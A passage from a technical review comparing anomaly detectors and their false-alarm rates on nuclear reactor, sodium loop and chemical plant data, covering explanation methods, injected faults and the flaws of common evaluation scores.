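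For about the first ten seconds of the replay, the reconstruction error triggered an alarm but the Shapley values did not identify any signal as the source, because the real reactor's readings had not yet moved far from the replayed ones. Operators who dismissed every alarm without an identified source would have dismissed this true one. The study does not report Shapley values for false alarms in normal operation, so it cannot show how many of those alarms they would help to dismiss.

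Replacing one signal at a time can also create combinations that no reactor produces, such as a collapsed power reading alongside an unchanged neutron count. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that many explanation methods ignore such dependence between signals, which makes them less reliable in complex monitoring systems.

### Forecasts, moving averages and rules

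Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, tested the opposite deception, in which the neutron counts show a shutdown while the reactor stays at high power. They trained a recurrent network on normal data only (hence "one-class") to forecast the neutron counts five seconds ahead from the last 30 seconds of eight signals. Its score is therefore a forecast error rather than a reconstruction error, but the threshold poses the same problem.

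Dahm and colleagues first compared each second's error with a threshold. They then switched to two moving averages and flagged a second if the error averaged more than 0.07 over the last five seconds or more than 0.04 over the last 60.

| Data | Flagged, single seconds above 0.1 | Flagged, moving averages |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.21% | 0.81% |
| Large power changes | 0.02% | 0.07% |
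| Real emergency shutdowns | 0.72% | 0.82% |
| Falsified seconds | about 16% to 20% | about 80% |

The first figure for falsified seconds is calculated from the reported accuracy. About a third of the seconds in those records are falsified, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 66%, and the single-second threshold scored only 72% to 73%. Averaging found about four times as many falsified seconds, but it also raised the false-alarm rate in normal operation almost fourfold, from about 12 flagged seconds in a typical cycle to 46. The gain in detection came from longer observation, before any explanation method was applied.

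Shapley values again helped to identify the falsified signals, but here those signals had negative values, because they agreed with the false neutron counts and made those counts easier to forecast. Signals that the attacker had left alone had values near zero. In the replay study, a falsified signal had a positive value because it raised the error. Operators could not interpret these values correctly without knowing how the engineers built the model and the baseline.

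Dahm and colleagues also wrote rules based on physical relationships between signals. One rule compares a control rod's recorded position with its direction of movement, and another compares the change in neutron counts with the signal for their rate of change. These rules are the best evidence in the three studies that a check after the alarm can reduce false alarms. Only 0.5% of the flagged seconds in normal operation broke the rod rule, and 0.8% broke the neutron-count rule. No flagged second from power changes or real shutdowns broke any rule.

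If the system confirmed only the flags that broke a rule, it would dismiss about 99% of the false flags in normal operation, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.81% to roughly 0.01%. It would keep every flag when only the neutron counts were false, and at least 94% when five signals were false. But when the neutron counts and their rate of change were false together, only 24.5% of the flags broke a rule, so the detection rate would fall from about 80% to 20%.

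The saving also applies only to the search for falsified data. A real leak that every sensor reports correctly breaks none of these rules, so the system would dismiss it. A failed position sensor could break the rod rule just as an attacker could, although Dahm and colleagues argue that an equipment malfunction cannot break a rule. They developed the rules from experience with PUR-1 and note that some relations in the reactor vary too much to express as rules.

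The group's later work separates detection from explanation. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model that runs alongside the reactor. The model includes a Shapley module for explanations, while one of its alarms comes from a chi-squared test on the difference between predicted and measured values. The paper's example sets the false-alarm probability at 5%, which would flag three normal seconds a minute on average if the test ran once a second. Engineers can reduce false alarms by adding a margin to the threshold or by raising an alarm only when flags persist.

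### Injected faults and real ones

All three studies used recordings from PUR-1 as normal data, so the noise is real, but the faults are artificial. Vasili and colleagues modelled their spikes on irregular readings that the radiation monitors occasionally produce. Replayed data have a precedent in the Stuxnet malware, which showed operators recorded normal readings during an attack on a nuclear facility.

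Altering one signal in a recording leaves the others unchanged. This resembles a failing instrument or a falsified reading, but not a fault in the reactor itself. A leak near the pool could raise the readings of several monitors together, and a change in the core would move the power, the neutron counts and perhaps the rods. The injected faults may therefore be easier to detect than real events because they break the relations between signals more clearly. The detection rates are weak evidence of how well leaks, worn pumps or other physical faults would be detected.

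The experiments also cover few separate events. The attention study altered one 300-second recording, and the six replay records repeat one scenario with more and more signals.

### Finding the source of an event that the detector missed

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, ran a broader test, with 156 manipulations of single sensors and actuators in two water systems and a simulated chemical plant. Their neural networks forecast each signal's next reading and raise an alarm when the total error exceeds the 99.95th percentile of its values on normal validation data. The researchers then ranked the signals from most to least suspicious and recorded the manipulated signal's position as a percentage of the number of signals. A random order would give 50% on average.

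| Method and situation | Average position of the manipulated signal |
|---|---|
| Largest error, when the alarm sounds | top 14% to 19% |
| SHAP, when the alarm sounds | top 19% to 22% |
| LEMNA, window starting with the manipulation | top 8% to 11% |
| LEMNA, manipulations that raised no alarm | top 11% to 14% |
| Largest error, manipulations that raised no alarm | top 33% to 38% |

At the moment of the alarm, SHAP did worse than picking the signal with the largest error. LEMNA, which explains a network by fitting simpler models around one input, did better when its window started exactly with the manipulation. It did almost as well on manipulations that the detector had missed, so the network's response contained information about the fault that the total error did not show.

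This is the strongest evidence in favour of explanation methods, but it does not establish that they can detect anomalies. Fung and colleagues gave LEMNA the start time of the manipulation, which nobody knows in service. A ranking also always has a signal at the top, even when the plant is healthy, and they did not test a threshold for distinguishing a healthy plant from a manipulated one. They suggest using such methods on stored data to investigate incidents afterwards. Smaller manipulations were harder to trace with every method.

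*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) found even weaker results for three detectors that were among the best at raising alarms. Their scores for individual signals identified the abnormal ones hardly better than chance. The scores did worst when an average of 4 to 12 signals were abnormal, and best when about 140 were.

### What an operator gains from knowing the source

Dahm and colleagues argue that their method helps operators check alarms by showing which signals are abnormal. If the operator knows that only the pool monitor has departed from its usual relation to reactor power, they can compare it with a second instrument and quickly confirm or dismiss the alarm. Otherwise, any of the six signals could be responsible.

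Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems how useful such information would be. Some complained that false positives already sent them on "wild goose chases". On a scale from one to five, participants gave an average of 4.3 to a list of ten suspected signals that omits the true source in 5% of cases, and 1.6 to one that omits it in 40%. A list of all 34 signals scored 2.4. The sample is small, but the ratings suggest that an inaccurate diagnosis is less useful than no diagnosis.

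An accurate diagnosis can make each false alarm cheaper, but it lowers the false-alarm rate only if the system uses it to suppress alarms. In the earlier radiation monitor example, a false alarm cost 500 dollars, and the best threshold was 118 counts. If knowing the source halved that cost, the best threshold would fall to 114 counts, and the monitor would flag 69% of leak days instead of 55%. False alarms would rise from about 13 a year to 28, but their total cost would stay close to 7,000 dollars a year.

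## How do detectors perform on a real plant at a tolerable false-alarm rate?

Few published tests measure detection on real equipment at a false-alarm rate operators could tolerate. The PUR-1 studies used real recordings, but their detectors flagged between 0.8% and 7% of normal seconds at the settings that caught most of the falsified data. Blakely compared 11 detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three flagged samples a day at one decision every 30 seconds. The comparison covered a test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 channels of sensor readings and control signals, and the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, with 53 channels. Classical methods caught most of the disturbances on both. Neural networks caught about half of the altered samples on the simulator and almost none on the loop.

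### One set of disturbances for two processes

Blakely wrote each disturbance once and applied it to copies of normal recordings from both processes, so that differences in detection would not come from using different faults. Each disturbance specifies the roles of instruments, such as a flow that oscillates, a pressure that should respond and a pump signal that should not. A separate list for each process matches these roles to its channels. Two of the nine disturbances need equipment that the simulated plant lacks, so only seven run on both.

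The size of a disturbance has to suit the channel. Each channel has an allowed range, which comes mostly from its own past readings. If the range starts at $\ell$ and has width $S$, the disturbed value is

$$x = \ell + S\,b, \qquad b \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$$

The Beta distribution gives numbers between zero and one, and its parameters determine whether they cluster around the channel's average or pile up at the ends. Blakely uses four severity tiers with different parameters. On one simulator channel, whose average lies 55% of the way up its range, they work out as follows:

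| Tier | Where the disturbed values fall | Standard deviation, as a share of the allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Around the average, spread like normal readings | 5% |
| 2 | Around the average, spread more widely within the range | 17% |
| 3 | Mostly near the two limits | 37% |
| 4 | Mostly near the limits of a range twice as wide | 75% |

For the reported detection rates, the program moved out-of-range tier-4 values back into the allowed range, so this tier is milder than the table suggests. The tiers also overlap. At tier 2, about four in ten values on this channel still lie within two normal standard deviations of the average.

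Blakely reports most results for tier 2 because nothing at that tier triggers an ordinary limit alarm. When sensors were pinned at abnormal values, such an alarm flagged none of the samples at tier 2, 67% at tier 3 and 83% at tier 4, with no false alarms. But across the eight disturbances that affected a channel with limits, its median detection rate was zero up to tier 3 and only 11% at tier 4. So even many large disturbances need a detector that monitors several channels together.

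### Detection at three false alarms a day

The 11 detectors belong to four families. The classical ones are Hotelling's T², PCA reconstruction, an isolation forest (which scores a sample by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest) and change-point detection, which looks for sudden changes. The neural ones are an autoencoder and an LSTM network that forecasts the next readings. Two other detectors model the statistical dependence between channels, and three learn which channels influence which others and look for changes in that pattern.

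The table gives the share of altered samples that the best detector in each family flagged at tier 2 with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. It omits one causal detector, which produced too few distinct scores for such a strict limit. It also omits replayed readings, because every family scored zero on them on both processes.

| Disturbance | Loop: classical | Loop: neural | Loop: dependency | Loop: causal | Simulator: classical | Simulator: neural | Simulator: dependency | Simulator: causal |
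|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermocouples move together | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| Flow readings oscillate | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Small setpoint changes, like an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Control loop becomes unstable | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Coupled channels shift together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
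| Sensors pinned at abnormal values | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | – | – | – |
| Sensors lose precision and gain noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the simulator, the classical family detects every disturbance except replayed readings. On the loop, it also misses the oscillating flow but detects the other seven of the nine disturbances at a rate of 100%. The best neural detection rate on the loop is 12%. Averaged over the seven disturbances that both processes share, including replayed readings, the neural detection rate falls from 49% on the simulator to 4% on the loop, and the classical rate falls from 86% to 72%.

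The classical column somewhat overstates how well those detectors would perform in practice, because it shows the best of four for each disturbance, while the neural column shows the better of two. An engineer does not know in advance which detector will work best on a coming fault. Running all four with a limit of 0.1% each could produce up to 12 false flags a day instead of three.

A single classical detector would miss some faults. Change-point detection scores how fast each channel changes and how much it fluctuates. A constant offset doesn't change the differences between successive readings, so when coupled channels shifted together, this detector's AUC on the loop was 0.500, the same as guessing. On pinned sensors, which change less than healthy ones, its AUC was about 0.44, so it tended to rank faulty data as more normal than healthy data. PCA reconstruction, which compares levels,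 had an AUC of 1.0000 on the pinned sensors. Blakely therefore warns against keeping only detectors that measure the same kind of quantity.

### An AUC of 0.965 and a detection rate of 10%

The autoencoder also looks good on the pinned sensors if one reads only its AUC, which is 0.965. At the 0.1% limit, however, the better of the two neural detectors flagged just 10% of these samples at tier 2. (Blakely does not say which tier the AUC belongs to, so the two figures may not match exactly.)

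Both can be true because, as with the radiation monitor, the AUC averages over all false-alarm rates. Rates up to 0.1% cover only a thousandth of the curve's width, so they add at most 0.001 to the area. An AUC of 0.965 is therefore compatible with any detection rate from zero to about 97% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

Suppose 10% of the faulty samples score higher than every normal sample. The other 90% score higher than most normal samples but lower than the most unusual 3.9%. The AUC, the probability that a random faulty sample outscores a random normal one, is then

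$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.961 \approx 0.965$$

With the threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, this detector flags only the top 10%. To flag the rest, engineers would have to accept false alarms on 3.9% of normal samples, about 112 a day.

If the scores of normal and faulty samples both followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.965 would correspond to a detection rate of 30% at the 0.1% limit. A rate of 10% suggests that the scores of normal samples on the loop have a longer upper tail than a Gaussian. Ordinary transients, which make up 3.4% of the labelled segments in the loop's record, are one possible cause, but Blakely did not investigate what produced the high scores in normal samples.

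Interpolating linearly between two points of the ROC curve can also overstate the detection rate. Suppose a window-based detector has 575 normal scores. One false alarm is a rate of 0.17%, so a 0.1% limit allows none. If the detection rate is zero with no false alarms and 50% with one, interpolation gives 29% at 0.1%, which no threshold can achieve. Blakely instead takes the last point within the limit, which here gives a detection rate of zero.

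### How far the Argonne result reaches

Blakely trained and tested the detectors on the same period, and also set the thresholds on scores from that data. A network usually has smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so the false-alarm rates are probably lower than they would be in future operation. This would tend to favour the neural detectors, so it is unlikely to explain their poor results, but Blakely did not measure the effect.

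The lack of tuning is a more serious objection. The autoencoder compresses each sample to four numbers on both processes, and Blakely never tried another width. By contrast, PCA kept as many components as it needed to cover 95% of the variance. If four numbers are too few for the loop's 143 channels, ordinary variation stays in the reconstruction error and hides the disturbances. Results also changed with the random starting weights. The standard deviation of the autoencoder's AUC over five training runs averaged 0.039 and reached 0.125.

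The autoencoder, the LSTM network, PCA and change-point detection each average the 30 largest channel scores, a compromise between adding up all the scores and using only the largest. This shared setting can affect the two processes differently, because 30 channels are a fifth of the loop's total but more than half of the simulator's.

Detection rates count samples, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that an event went unnoticed. During an hour-long disturbance, a detector that scores every sample and flags 12% of them raises about 14 flags, compared with about one every eight hours in normal operation, and operators could notice such a burst. High rates also need care, because samples from the same hour resemble each other. The plan for this work, set out in April slides titled *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026),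 was to use 50 disturbed hours for each test. If the final study kept that number, even a perfect score is compatible with missing up to 6% of such hours.

The disturbances are also artificial. Blakely wrote the altered values into finished recordings, so controllers could not react to a changed valve command, and the other channels show no response. Besides one being simulated and the other real, one process is a chemical plant and the other a sodium loop, so the study cannot show how much of the difference in detection comes from simulation. Blakely limited this problem by altering only temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and the commands that drive them, never chemical compositions.

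Steady operation makes up 96.4% of the loop's labelled segments, and the record contains no start-up or shutdown. Blakely expects neural networks to outperform classical methods at a plant that spends much of its time changing modes, but had no data to test this.

An earlier study from the same laboratory also ranked the autoencoder last. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors on recordings from Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, which also uses liquid sodium, with 15 kinds of disturbance. The average AUC was 0.785 for change-point detection, 0.636 for an LSTM network, 0.621 for a detector that monitors dependence between channels and 0.580 for the autoencoder. These averages depend heavily on the chosen mix of disturbance sizes, because they include disturbances at 1% of full size, among them an offset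 of 0.02 units, which hardly any detector could find.

### Thirty methods on pilot-plant data

Real faults develop more slowly than most artificial ones. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) compared 26 deep-learning and four classical methods on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and on a small distillation plant in Straubing, Germany. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators. Its operators recorded clogging, overheating, instrument failures and staff mistakes as they happened, and deliberately caused some kinds of fault that did not occur on their own.

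The average F1 score, which the researchers adapted to score the overlap between flagged and abnormal periods, was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant. Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to several differences:

- The simulator's faults are mostly sudden steps that last for the rest of the run, while clogging and wear begin as small deviations within normal variability.
- Controllers in the real plant counteract a fault and can mask its effect on the quantities they control.
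- Sensor noise is about 0.5% to 2% in the plant, compared with 0.1% in the simulator.

If the noise percentages refer to the reading, a fault that shifts a sensor by 2% is 20 standard deviations in the simulator, where noise is 0.1%, and any reasonable detector flags it. With 1% noise, the same shift is two standard deviations, and a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate flags only 14% of the faulty samples.

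Detection on the simulator is also so easy that the scores don't separate good methods from bad ones. Hartung and colleagues cite an untrained LSTM autoencoder that scored an F1 above 0.93 there. An earlier benchmark on the simulator, by Hartung, Franks and colleagues in 2023, concluded that reconstruction methods were the methods of choice, but on the plant data they have the lowest average F1 of the six types of method.

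In supporting tables, Hartung and colleagues also give the score of each method. The average for reconstruction methods is low mainly because two of the eight did very badly. The other six average 0.549, practically the same as the classical methods' 0.548. PCA and a plain autoencoder are close on both kinds of data:

| Method | F1, simulator | F1, real plant |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.863 | 0.545 |
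| Plain autoencoder | 0.878 | 0.564 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.904 | 0.567 |
| Average of all 30 methods | 0.859 | 0.532 |

Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning outperforms classical methods on real data, because the best deep method had a higher F1 than the best classical one in each of the three sets of runs. But they tested 26 deep methods and only four classical ones, which gave the deep methods more chances at a high score. The classical methods have the highest average of any type on another measure, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against detection rate. These results still differ from Blakely's, where the classical methods were far ahead. Hartung and colleagues tuned each method's settings and used faults that developed in a running plant, while Blakely used fixed settings and added disturbances to recordings.

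Neither measure in this benchmark fixes a false-alarm rate. Abnormal periods are also very common in the test data, which raises the F1 of a detector that always signals an alarm. If a share $p$ of the samples is abnormal, such a detector has an ordinary F1 of $2p/(1+p)$.

| Process in the real plant | Abnormal share of the test data | Ordinary F1 of a permanent alarm | Average F1 of the 30 methods | Best F1 |
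|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Purification of an ether mixture | 36% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used their adapted F1. Even so, it is hard to tell from a score of 0.54 on the butanol data whether operators could use the detector.

More real data would help settle such questions. *NoBOOM* (2025) is a public collection of data sets from chemical processes, including labelled recordings from a running plant at the chemical company BASF.

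### Faults of several sizes

Unlike recordings, simulation lets engineers produce the same malfunction at several sizes. Kim and Zhang (2025), in *A Robust Anomaly Detection System for Nuclear Power Plants*, used this to compare detectors on 239 simulated process variables from a nuclear plant. They combined four models that reconstruct the readings (PCA and three neural networks) with two ways of deciding from the residuals whether to raise an alarm, and measured performance at different malfunction levels.

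Results broken down by fault size are more useful than one average, because the average depends on the mix of faults in the test set. In the invented 20-sensor plant, the squared error would look excellent on a test set of mostly large faults and useless on one of mostly small faults.

Kim and Zhang suggest measures that can reflect engineers' preferences, including weighted areas under the ROC curve. The ordinary AUC includes false-alarm rates that the plant would never accept, and a weighted version can correct this by giving those rates little or no weight. But a detector that finds small malfunctions in a simulator may miss them in a noisier plant, so engineers would still have to repeat the measurement on real recordings.

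### Scores that hide false alarms

Researchers often choose the threshold that gives each detector its highest F1 on each recording. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *DQE*, call this inconsistent because each detector runs at its own optimised threshold, and a slight change in how researchers choose that threshold can alter the results considerably. Such a threshold can also allow far more false alarms than operators would tolerate.

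Point adjustment hides even more. With this method, a single flag anywhere in an abnormal period counts as detecting every sample in it. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to alert the operators, but a long period makes it easy to score by luck. A detector that flags samples at random with probability $q$ hits a period of $L$ samples at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^L$$

A detector that flags each sample at random with probability $q = 1\%$ has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one sample in an abnormal period of $L = 500$ samples. In a test of 10,000 samples with two such periods, it flags about 10 of the 1,000 abnormal samples and 90 of the 9,000 normal ones, so its ordinary F1 is about 0.02. In about 99 tests out of 100 it flags at least one sample in each period, and point adjustment then counts all 1,000 abnormal samples as detected. This raises its F1 to 0.96, although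 the detector uses no plant data and would flag about 29 normal samples a day with one sample every 30 seconds.

Areas under the curve, which cover all thresholds, avoid arbitrary choices of this kind. *VUS* (Boniol, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested nine existing measures with ten detection methods on 900 time series. Areas under the curve were more robust than threshold-based measures to noisy scores, labels slightly misaligned in time, and changes in how common anomalies were. The paper extended these areas by also averaging over different tolerances around the labelled start and end of an event. Averaging over thresholds is reasonable for comparing methods across many kinds of data when nobody has yet decided how many false alarms are acceptable. A plant has to decide, and the average then consists mostly of thresholds it would never use.

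### What newer measures reward

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, list nine properties that a good measure should have. For example, it should score a detector higher for finding an additional event, raising fewer false alarms, raising one alarm during an event instead of several, or raising it earlier. None of the 37 existing measures they checked had all nine properties, so they constructed two that do, LARM and a stricter version called ALARM. Hartung and colleagues name ALARM as a candidate for future benchmarks.

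One of the nine properties is debatable for safety monitoring. If two detectors raise the same number of alarms during an event and one also raises a single false alarm, the measure must score the other higher, even if it recognised the event much later. Wagner and colleagues justify this on the grounds that false alarms reduce trust. For a coolant leak, however, an hour's earlier warning may matter far more than one needless check. They allow engineers to relax or tighten the properties for a particular use.

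Li and colleagues give two examples of what the usual scores overlook. In one, a detector covers most of a single event and misses all the others, while a second detector briefly flags every event. The ordinary F1 is 0.33 for the detector that misses most events and 0.05 for the one that finds them all. In the other, two detectors spend equally long in false alarm and have the same F1 and AUC, but one has a few long episodes and the other has many scattered ones, which would interrupt operators more often. Li and colleagues propose a measure that separately scores whether a detector finds each event, how close its near misses are, and how long and scattered its false alarms are. It ranks the detectors correctly in both examples, but it also averages over all thresholds.

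Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CCE*, use a measure that favors detectors whose scores are high and steady during events and low and steady otherwise. It averages over whole periods, so brief false alarms barely affect it. Three high scores among a day's 2,880 samples change the average by about 0.1%. Because it first rescales all scores to run from zero to one, a single extreme spike in normal operation can push the scores of every real event below 0.5, the default level at which the measure starts to give credit for an event.

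A fixed false-alarm rate is simpler than any of these measures, but a test also has to count alarm episodes and measure the delay. The AUC may still be adequate for ranking detectors. Blakely ranked them on both processes and measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation (one for identical orders, zero for unrelated ones). The correlation was 0.56 when ranking by AUC and 0.54 when ranking by detection rate at the 0.1% limit. Agreement was weaker at tier 2 alone and could easily be due to chance there. Even with a correlation of 0.56, about one pair of detectors in five is in the opposite order on the real loop.
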